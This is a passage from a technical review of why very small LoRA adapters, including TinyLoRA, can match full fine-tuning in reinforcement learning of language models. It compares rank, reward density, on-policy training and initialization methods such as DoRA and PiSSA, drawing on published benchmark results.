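1. Singular value decomposition finds the input directions to which $W$ responds most strongly, the output directions they lead to, and the strength of each response. TinyLoRA keeps the top two of each, in the matrices $V$, $U$ and $\Sigma$, and does not train them.
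2. A small matrix $R$, with two rows and two columns, mixes these two directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of $R$ directly, which takes four numbers per weight matrix.
3. TinyLoRA instead makes $R$ a weighted sum of $u$ fixed random matrices $P_1, \ldots, P_u$. It trains only their weights, $v_1, \ldots, v_u$.
4. To reduce the total further, several weight matrices share the same trained numbers.

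The result is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + \cdots + v_u P_u$$

With $u = 1$, the random matrix determines which change the adapter can make to $W$, and training sets only that change's size and sign. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one number per matrix gives 196 trained parameters. An adapter with 13 parameters shares each number across about 15 matrices. Anyone with the original model can recompute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and the random matrices can be recreated from a seed, so only the 13 numbers need storing. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes.

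Morris and colleagues also tested how best to use a small number of parameters. Keeping two directions worked slightly better than keeping one, but keeping more than two made the results worse. Giving each matrix one parameter of its own also worked better than giving it several shared with many other matrices.

### TinyLoRA on grade-school maths

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which has 7,500 training problems. The GRPO runs made three passes through the problems, sampling four answers to each problem per pass. The researchers tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged over three random seeds. With 13 trained parameters, the model reached 91% accuracy under GRPO and 83% under supervised fine-tuning. With 120, it reached 95% under GRPO and 84% under supervised fine-tuning.

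A GRPO run of this length has 90,000 episodes, so its rewards can carry up to 90,000 bits, but the 13-parameter adapter can store only 208 bits. By these figures, a model can score well on GSM8K while retaining very little of the information in its rewards, so counting one bit per episode greatly overestimates the capacity it needs. The bit counts don't by themselves explain why supervised training does so much worse at the same size, because the two methods also train on different text.

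How much the model improved is hard to say, because the paper gives two figures for its accuracy before training. The text puts it at 76%, but the table of results on harder tests puts it at 88.2%:

| Training | Accuracy | Change from 76% | Change from 88.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 13 parameters | 91% | +15 | +2.8 |
| GRPO, 120 parameters | 95% | +19 | +6.8 |
| Supervised, 13 parameters | 83% | +7 | −5.2 |
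| Supervised, 120 parameters | 84% | +8 | −4.2 |

If the lower baseline is right, training 13 parameters with GRPO produces most of the possible improvement. If the higher baseline is right, it removes only about a quarter of the model's errors, and supervised training makes the model worse. With either baseline, GRPO scores 8 to 11 points higher than supervised training at the same adapter size.

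The 88.2% may belong to a different model. Morris and colleagues took it from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study that applied GRPO to base models (models without instruction tuning). In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 88.0% on GSM8K, 64.0% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition. The table that lists 88.2% has nearly the same scores for the other two tests, 64.6% and 30.0%. The 76% is also uncertain, because the same table lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

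### Harder tests

For harder problems, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 of the more difficult examples in SimpleRL-Zoo's dataset. They then averaged accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500 and four harder maths tests:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not listed |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
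| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters gives the Instruct model 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical training, gets only 29% with the same number. Even with 100,352 parameters, it gets 80% and scores 4.5 points below full fine-tuning.

About two-thirds of that 4.5-point gap comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Full fine-tuning solved three more problems on each. But it was also ahead on three of the other four tests and tied on the fourth, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The gap is also weak evidence about ordinary adapters, because 100,352 parameters is only about 4% of the number in a rank-1 adapter.

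Morris and colleagues ran only the small adapters themselves and took the results for the untrained models and for full fine-tuning from SimpleRL-Zoo. They kept most of that study's settings, but differences in software or testing could still shift the scores in both columns. If SimpleRL-Zoo's figures in the first column are for the base model, the 87% comes from comparing an adapter on one model with full fine-tuning of another.

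Larger models seem to need fewer trained parameters. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 parameters achieves 29% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 252 achieves 80%. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks by changing just a handful of them, but this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

### An independent test of TinyLoRA

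Kulkarni and colleagues trained ten models from four families with GRPO and TinyLoRA, in a simplified version in which all matrices share the same trained numbers. For comparison, they also trained ordinary adapters. The improvements on MATH-500, in percentage points, were:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6.9 | +8.5 |
| 256 | +16.9 | +21.7 |
| Rank-32 adapter (81 million) | +28.5 | +30.4 |

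With 256 parameters, TinyLoRA achieves 59% and 71% of the improvement from the rank-32 adapter. Very small adapters therefore work, but on the base model the shortfall is larger than Morris and colleagues reported for a similar number of parameters. Sharing parameters across all matrices may have weakened TinyLoRA, as may the learning rates, which Kulkarni and colleagues set by a fixed rule instead of tuning them. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even the ordinary adapter gained only 2.9 points, probably because this model had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

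For the smallest adapters, the training method also limits the result. Because these adapters have only a few parameters, Kulkarni and colleagues could search for good values directly. Their program tries a set of values, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next set. On Qwen2.5-7B with two parameters, this search raised the MATH-500 score by 7.1 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.2. Both methods used the same frozen directions and random matrices, so better values existed than the ones GRPO found.

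The way a model produces its answers turns out to matter even more. A model can sample each token at random according to its probabilities, or always choose the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. Kulkarni and colleagues measured accuracy both ways after training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH alone:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
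|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 51.0 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 68.6 |

On GSM8K, training 16 parameters raises accuracy by 14.8 points with sampling but by only 0.7 points with greedy decoding. The trained model's sampled answers are still less accurate than the untrained model's greedy answers. Most of the gain with sampling therefore comes from making the model less likely to sample a bad token, and very little comes from solving problems it couldn't solve before. On MATH-500, training 16 parameters also raises greedy accuracy by 4.6 points, so some of the learning goes beyond reducing sampling errors.

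### Why Qwen needs so few parameters

Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama for its GSM8K and MATH runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematical performance. This makes it hard to tell what a Qwen model learns during reinforcement learning and what it had already learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data included many similar problems with solutions, a small adapter may only need to make the model apply what it learned more reliably.

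Comparisons between model families are consistent with this. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters but reached 85% with 500. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and training only has to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that adapters mainly teach a model the format of good reasoning. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

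Kulkarni and colleagues found that TinyLoRA with up to four parameters improved Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. But early in training, these models solved 1–3% of the training problems, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5-7B. In 90–97% of their groups of four answers, all four earned the same reward, so those groups contributed nothing to the update. The gains may therefore have been small because the problems were too hard for these models, rather than because the adapters were too small. Llama's score of 85% on the easier GSM8K problems suggests that a few hundred parameters can be enough when the model sometimes answers correctly.

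For these reasons, the Llama runs at Thinking Machines Lab are better evidence for rank-1 adapters than any result on Qwen. However, Llama may also have seen similar problems before these runs, since GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021. The larger DeepMath runs used a Qwen model, so they have the same limitation as TinyLoRA.

### Larger models and other kinds of reward

*SRPO* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, using its own reinforcement-learning method. On Qwen3-32B, full fine-tuning scored 82.0% and 87.3% on two benchmarks, and a rank-128 adapter scored 79.7% and 86.0%. On Qwen3-8B, the adapter was 1.6 and 1.1 points behind. These gaps may come from the choice of which layers to adapt. *SRPO* lists 52 million parameters for a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B, while *Structure Over Scale* lists 174 million for the same rank and model. The adapters in *SRPO* evidently left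 out many weight matrices, which puts them at a disadvantage if those include feed-forward matrices.

The one-bit argument is harder to apply to a learned reward model, because the model's score for each answer can take many values. Thinking Machines Lab, Hugging Face and kalomaze all used rule-based rewards, so their results do not cover learned reward models.

There is also little evidence about agents that act over many steps. A rank-1 adapter came close to full fine-tuning on the name-sorting task in prime-rl, which takes several turns but is simple. The database agents described earlier, trained with rank-64 adapters, learned to run queries over up to five turns, but they were not compared with a fully fine-tuned model. Neither experiment resembles a programming task with hundreds of actions, where the model also reads large amounts of new text between its outputs.

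## Few bits, or training on the model's own outputs

Rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning often needs a higher rank. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to rewards carrying very little information. If that is right, a training signal with more bits per episode should need a larger adapter. A rival explanation is that training a model on its own outputs requires only a small change in its behavior, so a small adapter is enough however many bits the signal carries.

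The most direct test so far supports the small-change explanation, because rank 1 was enough even when every token had its own reward. But the test was a student project with short runs, and even its densest reward signal could have carried barely enough information to fill a rank-1 adapter, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Two differences between the methods

Supervised and reinforcement learning runs usually differ both in how many targets or rewards each answer has and in whether the answer came from the model being trained or from another source, such as a person or a larger model. If an adapter does well in one kind of run and badly in the other, either difference could be the cause.

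This problem affects the TinyLoRA results. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needs 100 to 1,000 times as many trained parameters as reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. As they acknowledge, their supervised runs used answers that the model had not written, and the result might change if the model were trained on its own outputs.

The two differences can also occur separately:

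| | The model's own outputs | Another writer's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer | Ordinary policy-gradient training | Policy-gradient training on another model's answers |
| A signal for every token | On-policy distillation | Supervised fine-tuning |

Low-rank adapters should struggle in the bottom row if the number of bits determines the rank needed, and in the right-hand column if what matters is whether the model trains on its own outputs.

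On-policy distillation is therefore the most informative case. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This number is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 essay *On-Policy Distillation* uses it as the token's advantage. By the lab's count, an answer of $N$ tokens then supplies on the order of $N$ bits instead of one.

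### The reward-density test

Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, varied the density of the reward and kept everything else the same. The work is a solo final project for a Stanford course in 2026. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems with GRPO and three kinds of reward:

- **Outcome:** one reward per answer, for a correct final result.
- **Process:** one reward per line of reasoning, from a reward model called Math-Shepherd.
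- **Distillation:** one reward per token, from a Qwen3-8B teacher.

For each reward, Gernitis trained adapters at five ranks as well as the full model, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 54 runs. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. The average scores after training, in percent, were:

| Rank | Outcome | Process (best checkpoint) | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
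| 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| 64 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

Rank 1 came within 2 points of full fine-tuning with all three rewards, and higher ranks brought no consistent benefit.

The process column shows the best checkpoints because those runs later collapsed. Accuracy peaked between steps 20 and 40 and fell to zero by about step 80. The method summed the rewards for all later lines, so answers with many lines produced very large advantages. The model learned to write more and more lines, until it reached the 1,536-token limit before giving an answer. Full fine-tuning collapsed in the same way, so the adapters were not the cause.

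The test set had only 100 problems, so a single run's score has a random error of about 5 points. In the table, rank 4 with outcome rewards scored 8.6 points below full fine-tuning, about three times the standard deviation across the full fine-tuning runs. This contradicts Gernitis's statement that every adapter scored within one standard deviation of full fine-tuning. Rank 1 did much better than rank 4, so rank 4's low score is more likely due to chance than to a lack of capacity. In the distillation runs, full fine-tuning improved by only 4.5 points, so rank 1 needed only a small gain to match it.

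A larger problem is that the runs were so short. Each had 100 steps with 16 answers per step, or 1,600 answers, so outcome rewards could supply at most 1,600 bits. Distillation gave the densest signal, but each run would have produced only 2.5 million tokens even if every answer had reached the length limit. At one bit per token, that is just enough to fill a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of this model, which has about 1.1 million parameters and could store about 2.2 million bits.

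Gernitis concludes that the experiment falsifies the capacity explanation, but the explanation didn't clearly predict a failure at this scale. The results do show that a per-token reward doesn't by itself make rank 1 inadequate. Gernitis notes that the results may not apply to larger models or to skills the original model lacks.

The work is careful for a course project. Gernitis wrote the GRPO code by hand, checked it against Hugging Face's implementation, and tried several learning rates for both adapters and full fine-tuning. He used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, for most of the other software. Cost and memory limits made the final runs smaller than planned, and no independent group appears to have repeated them.

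### On-policy distillation at larger scale

Thinking Machines Lab used far more data. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on worked solutions from OpenThoughts3, then continued with on-policy distillation. A rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning on AIME 2024 by 13% after supervised training and by 6% after distillation. Both stages provide a signal for every token, so the number of bits per token does not explain why the gap narrowed.

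Other differences between distillation and supervised training might explain the results. The distillation stage used about 77,000 prompts to reach its target score, compared with 400,000 for supervised training. The supervised runs also used large batches, which can hurt adapters for reasons unrelated to capacity. Distillation started from models that had already had supervised training, so the remaining gap could be left over from that stage.

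In another experiment, the lab trained a rank-128 adapter on Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model with an adapter of the same rank. Because the teacher used the same base model and rank, the student's adapter was certain to have enough capacity to match it. Distillation reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had needed 70.

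A denser signal does not necessarily require a larger adapter, because the adapter only has to store the final change to the model. In this case, that change was the same whether training gave one reward per answer or one per token. The extra bits made learning faster, but many of them must have been redundant, since distillation on a single prompt, with 5,120 sampled answers, came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024.

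*SRPO* uses the student as its own teacher. After an attempt, the model writes a few notes on what went wrong. These notes are added to its prompt, and it then scores every token of the student's answers. A rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME 2024, which is about half a problem lower.

*SRPO* suggests that dense signals suit low-rank adapters because each example provides more information about the gradient. The capacity explanation implies the opposite. But *SRPO* bases this suggestion on a comparison with the 13% gap at Thinking Machines Lab, which came from a different experiment at a quarter of the rank. *SRPO* also says its adapters cover all attention and feed-forward layers, which is hard to reconcile with the small parameter counts it lists.

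In another *SRPO* experiment, the student scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 when it learned from its own answers and 68.0% when it learned from text written by the teacher. So the source of the text affects learning even when every token has a signal. The experiment did not vary the rank, so it doesn't show how large an adapter each kind of training needs.

### How far the model has to move

The small-change explanation draws on research into forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on maths, science questions and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting was closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the trained and original models' output probabilities differed on the new task.

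Their theory explains why reinforcement learning needs so little movement. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability $P$. Among all the ways to be right every time, the one closest to the original model is to keep its own correct answers, in their original proportions, and drop the wrong ones. The distance is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

If the original model solves a problem 25% of the time, one that always solves it can be just 2 bits away, however long the answers are. Supervised training might instead make the model always write one particular 400-token solution. If the original model needed an average of 1 bit per token to predict that text, the new model is 400 bits away, because it has learned another writer's exact wording as well as how to solve the problem.

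This distance is also measured in bits, but it is the size of the change in the model, whereas the bits in the one-bit argument measure the information that the rewards supply. A teacher can supply a reward for each of 400 tokens and still require only a 2-bit change in the model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution under assumptions that neural networks do not strictly satisfy. They also tested the idea on science questions with four training methods:

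| Method | Text | Uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Model's own | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Model's own | No |
| SimPO | From outside | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | From outside | No |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model has just generated. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The source of the training text therefore mattered more than whether training penalized wrong answers.

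Training on the model's own outputs may matter only because it keeps the required change small. In a simple image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

In a similar example from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, the rank-32 adapters described earlier matched their RL-trained teachers even though they were trained on text the teachers had generated. The teachers differed little from the original models. Given the same preceding text, the top-ranked next tokens of a teacher and its original model differed at only 1–4% of positions, and the teacher's top token was nearly always among the original model's top five.

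*Rethinking RL* also reports that replacing only those tokens reproduces the teacher's accuracy exactly. With greedy decoding, this is true almost by definition, because correcting every disagreement produces the teacher's own answer, so the informative result is how few tokens need correcting.

Even this experiment doesn't rule out the capacity explanation. The adapters trained on 100 problems, and the smallest had at least 4 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter and 1 bit per token, the text for each problem would have to be about 80,000 tokens long to fill the smallest adapter.

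Training a model on text it generated once, before training began, is not enough to keep the change to the model small. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers to Tulu3 prompts, and its instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. This may be because each batch differs slightly from the model's usual output by chance, so after a few updates the model has changed and the fixed dataset no longer matches it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that supervised training only on the starting model's outputs does not prevent forgetting, but that generating new outputs every epoch greatly reduces it.

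Some evidence also suggests that good solutions are common near the original weights. In *Iterative RandOpt*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, kept the altered models that did best on GSM8K, and distilled them into one. After four rounds, the model scored 92.9%, which they report as better than GRPO for the same amount of computation. Random search over billions of weights would be unlikely to work if good solutions were rare. But this result comes from one model on an easy test, and the search did not use low-rank changes.

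The small-change explanation does not establish that a small change in behavior needs only a low-rank update, and in principle it could still require changing the weights in many directions. Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare adapters of different ranks, and they found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly.

### Separating signal from noise

Morris and colleagues offer another explanation, described earlier. They argue that rewards separate the useful features of an answer from the incidental ones, while supervised examples do not.

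This separation may come partly from training on the model's own outputs. If $P$ is again the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \mid y \text{ is correct}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average supervised gradient over the model's own correct answers. The equation means that training on these answers moves the model in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. Phrases that are equally common in right and wrong answers have no average effect, even without a penalty for wrong answers. The equation does not hold for another writer's text, where the average gradient also pulls the model toward that writer's style.

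To simplify their theoretical argument, Morris and colleagues assume that supervised examples follow the distribution of the model's own correct answers. Under that assumption, the noise would cancel in supervised training too, given enough fresh examples. The argument is stronger for text written by other people, which their experiments used. It therefore explains their results but doesn't show that supervised training itself needs more parameters.

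In the July 2026 essay discussed earlier, Beren Millidge proposes that the few bits in a reward are about the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining are about wording that doesn't affect success. He adds that reinforcement learning works only if the original model is already close to the solution, which fits the small-change explanation. He calls his account speculative and offers no experiments on adapter size.

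His main evidence is that supervised training on a model's own successful answers does worse than reinforcement learning, despite having a target for every token. But for a single prompt, both methods update the model in the same direction on average, because the policy gradient is $\nabla_\theta P = P\,\nabla_\theta \log P$. Any difference must come from something else, such as how much weight each prompt gets, how noisy the updates are, or how old the sampled answers are. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, 1–0 Reinforce performed much like GRPO.

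Gernitis's results fit Millidge's account better. The distillation runs had the densest signal but ended about 10 points below the outcome runs, perhaps because they rewarded the model for resembling the teacher rather than for being right. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* similarly notes that when a model acts as its own teacher, some of the tokens on which teacher and student disagree most may reflect only style. Distillation worked much better when Thinking Machines Lab used a teacher already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

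### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related methods left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. A sparse update need not be low-rank, so this result does not by itself explain why small adapters are enough.

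A sparse update changes few entries of a matrix but can still have high rank, meaning that it affects many directions. Adding 0.1 times the identity to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as in the earlier example, changes only 0.02% of its 16.8 million entries, but the change has full rank. A rank-1 adapter changes every entry if neither its column nor its row contains a zero.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates that were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A rank-1 adapter cannot reproduce such an update, so when it matches full fine-tuning, it must reach similar behavior through different weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every training method they tested. The rank of the full update therefore doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need different adapters.

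The sparsity may be mostly a rounding effect. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than 0.00006. At a learning rate of 0.000001, one Adam step changes a weight by only about that much. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

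Rounding could also raise the measured rank. If training made a rank-1 change and the program then rounded the weights, only some entries would change, in an irregular pattern that would probably have a high rank.

The sparsity finding still shows that most weights move very little in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself. They found comparable sparsity with methods that use fixed datasets, when the model had already had supervised training on similar data. These results are consistent with the small-change explanation, but they concern the size of the change, not its rank.

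### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would fill all four cells of the table of training methods above, using the same model, prompts and teacher. The student would train on either its own answers or the teacher's, with either a signal for every token or one reward per answer. Each cell would need full fine-tuning and a range of adapter ranks starting at 1, with a separate learning-rate sweep for full fine-tuning and for each rank.

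The runs would have to be long enough for the training signal to exceed the capacity of the smallest adapter. On Qwen3-1.7B, 20 million tokens at one bit each would be about nine times what a rank-1 adapter can store. If the number of bits in the signal sets the required rank, rank 1 should fall behind full fine-tuning both in on-policy distillation and in supervised training on the teacher's text. If it falls behind only in supervised training, that would favor the small-change explanation.

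The experiment should also vary how different the teacher is from the student. A nearby teacher could be a version of the student already trained with reinforcement learning, and a distant one could be a larger model with a different style of reasoning. If the size of the change is what matters, a small adapter should be able to imitate the nearby teacher even when trained on the teacher's text. It should struggle to imitate the distant teacher fully even when trained on the student's own answers, because the student must change just as much by the end, whichever text it trains on.

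## Where reinforcement learning with adapters falls short or collapses

Several experiments contradict the finding that adapters of any rank match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. In one study, a rank-1 adapter brought no improvement. In another, rank 1 worked well but training failed at ranks 128 and 256. Some adapters also failed because of their initial values.

Most of these failures seem to come from problems with training rather than a lack of capacity. The main evidence that rank 1 is too small is a gap of about two points in a study that used the same learning rate for every method and reported one run per setting.

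### Telling too little capacity from unstable training

An adapter with too little capacity should improve the model at first and then level off below full fine-tuning. It should not make the model much worse, because the adapter could keep the original score by staying at its starting values. A higher rank should narrow the gap to full fine-tuning, but a better learning rate should not close it.

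In unstable training, the reward typically rises and then falls, sometimes to zero, because the updates change the model too much. Results often differ widely between random seeds. A lower or decaying learning rate may prevent the collapse. The score can also stay near its starting point at any rank, either because the model almost never earns a reward or because the updates are too small.

### The expressivity floor

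Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared over 12 ways of training a small number of parameters. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the *Tina* experiments and trained it with DAPO on about 17,400 maths problems. Each run had 1,024 steps, with eight answers per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The learning rate was 0.00001 throughout. The overall scores on six maths benchmarks, in percent, included:

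| Method | What it trains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 44.9 |
| Standard adapter, rank 1 | Two thin matrices | 40.5 |
| Standard adapter, rank 8 | Two thin matrices | 42.3 |
| Standard adapter, rank 16 | Two thin matrices | 43.9 |
| Standard adapter, rank 32 | Two thin matrices | 42.5 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | Two thin matrices and column lengths | 46.6 |
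| Layer-normalization tuning | Existing scales and offsets | 41.8 |
| VeRA | Scaling factors around fixed random matrices | 40.7 |
| IA³ | Scaling factors for internal signals | 22.3 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has an "expressivity floor", a minimum trainable capacity below which a model cannot learn complex reasoning. They place rank-1 adapters, VeRA and IA³ below it.

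The experiment had little room to detect such a floor, because even full fine-tuning gained only 4.4 points. The study's overall scores also differ from the plain averages of its six listed benchmark scores. Those averages are 36.6 for both the original model and the rank-32 adapter, 38.8 for full fine-tuning and 34.5 for rank 1. By that measure, the standard adapter brought no overall improvement even at rank 32.

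The gap at rank 1 is also no larger than a difference between algorithms that Yin and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. Switching from DAPO to GRPO lowered the rank-32 adapter's score from 42.5 to 40.5, the same score as rank 1. Without repeated training runs, the same caution should apply to differences between ranks.

The number of trained parameters does not explain the ranking either. Layer-normalization tuning trains 0.0035% of the model and scores 41.8. The study lists 0.0015% for a rank-1 adapter, but this seems to be an error. A rank-32 adapter trains 1.55%, so a rank-1 adapter should train 1/32 of that, about 0.048%. The rank-1 adapter therefore had about 14 times as many trainable parameters as layer-normalization tuning but scored lower.

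IA³ scored 18 points below the original model. A lack of capacity can't explain the decline, because IA³ can match the original model by leaving all its scaling factors at 1, where they start.

A poor learning rate could explain much of the apparent floor. Adapters usually need a higher rate than full fine-tuning, but here both used the same one. The other rates Yin and colleagues list for their tests are all below 0.00001. A rank-1 adapter might have improved at 0.00003 or 0.0001. Counting bits also gives no reason to expect the adapter to run short of capacity, since the run had about 131,000 answers, each providing at most one bit, and a rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly 700,000 parameters.

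### DoRA

The best method in the comparison was DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation), which scored higher than full fine-tuning. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a direction and a length, and trains the two separately:

$$W' = m \cdot \frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert_c}$$

The denominator divides each column of $W + BA$ by its length, so the adapter affects only the column's direction. The trained vector $m$ then gives each column a new length. At the start of training, $m$ holds the original lengths and $BA$ is zero, so the model is unchanged.

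A standard adapter has to change direction and length together. DoRA can also make changes that no low-rank adapter can. For example, making every column 10% longer adds $0.1W$ to the matrix, which has the same rank as $W$. A DoRA update can therefore affect thousands of directions even when $B$ and $A$ have rank 1.

Yin and colleagues advise researchers to stop using standard adapters for reinforcement learning, but their larger experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model, gives little support for this. DoRA scored 55.0 and a standard adapter 54.8. The best score, 55.5, came from LoRA+, a standard adapter trained with a higher learning rate for $B$ than for $A$. This suggests better tuning may help as much as a new design. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning or rank-1 adapters.

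### Why PiSSA fails

The worst method, PiSSA, scored 0.2%. Like TinyLoRA, it starts with a singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. It then moves the $r$ largest rank-1 pieces into the adapter and freezes the rest of the matrix:

$$B_0 = U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}, \qquad A_0 = \Sigma_r^{1/2}V_r^\top, \qquad W_{\text{frozen}} = W - B_0A_0$$

The columns of $U_r$ and $V_r$ are the output and input directions of these pieces, and the singular values in $\Sigma_r$ are their sizes. The frozen matrix and the adapter add up to $W$, so training begins from the original model. A related method, MiLoRA, moves the smallest pieces instead and scored 18.0%. Both adapters have as many trainable parameters as a standard adapter of the same rank, so they did not fail for lack of capacity.

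Yin and colleagues argue that PiSSA fails because it forces updates into a weight matrix's main directions. They cite research showing that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights outside those directions. They argue that MiLoRA starts so close to zero that the gradients soon move its updates into the main directions too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, found evidence against both explanations. MiLoRA's starting product $B_0A_0$ had a norm of 5.11, well above zero, while a standard adapter starts at exactly zero and still trains stably. In their runs, MiLoRA's updates stayed concentrated in the smallest directions.

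They then built an adapter that uses PiSSA's input directions but leaves out the singular values and sets $B$ to zero. They called it LoRA-RLPO, and made a matching version for the smallest directions, LoRA-RLMO. All the adapters had rank 16 and trained for 500 steps on the same model and problems that Yin and colleagues used, with a decaying learning rate. The average scores on five maths tests, with standard deviations over several seeds, were:

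| Initialization | Directions | Scaled by singular values | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | No | 62.4 ± 3.0 |
| PiSSA | Largest | Yes | 4.6 ± 3.3 |
| LoRA-RLPO | Largest | No | 65.0 ± 0.6 |
| MiLoRA | Smallest | Yes | 51.7 ± 1.0 |
| LoRA-RLMO | Smallest | No | 63.8 ± 1.6 |

So reinforcement learning can succeed when adapters start in the main directions. The scores aren't comparable with those of Yin and colleagues, because on four of the five tests a problem counts as solved if any of 4 or 32 attempts is correct.

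PiSSA's large starting values are a better explanation. In a standard adapter, $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have no effect at first. In PiSSA, changes to both matrices affect the model from the first step, and the large values in $A$ and $B$ amplify those changes. The effect resembles training with too high a learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with OLoRA, which starts from the same directions as PiSSA but without the singular values. They prove that PiSSA's first update is at least $\sigma_r$ times as large as OLoRA's, where $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value in PiSSA's adapter. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but their experiments used a version of Adam, which rescales gradients, so the factor in the experiments should be closer to the square root of $\sigma_r$. OLoRA collapsed later and less severely than PiSSA. The equivalent change to MiLoRA made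 it almost as stable as a standard adapter.

A decaying learning rate also helped. MiLoRA became nearly as stable as a standard adapter, although PiSSA still collapsed late in training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PiSSA averaged 55.6% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 44 points across seeds, so some runs must have worked well while others failed almost completely.

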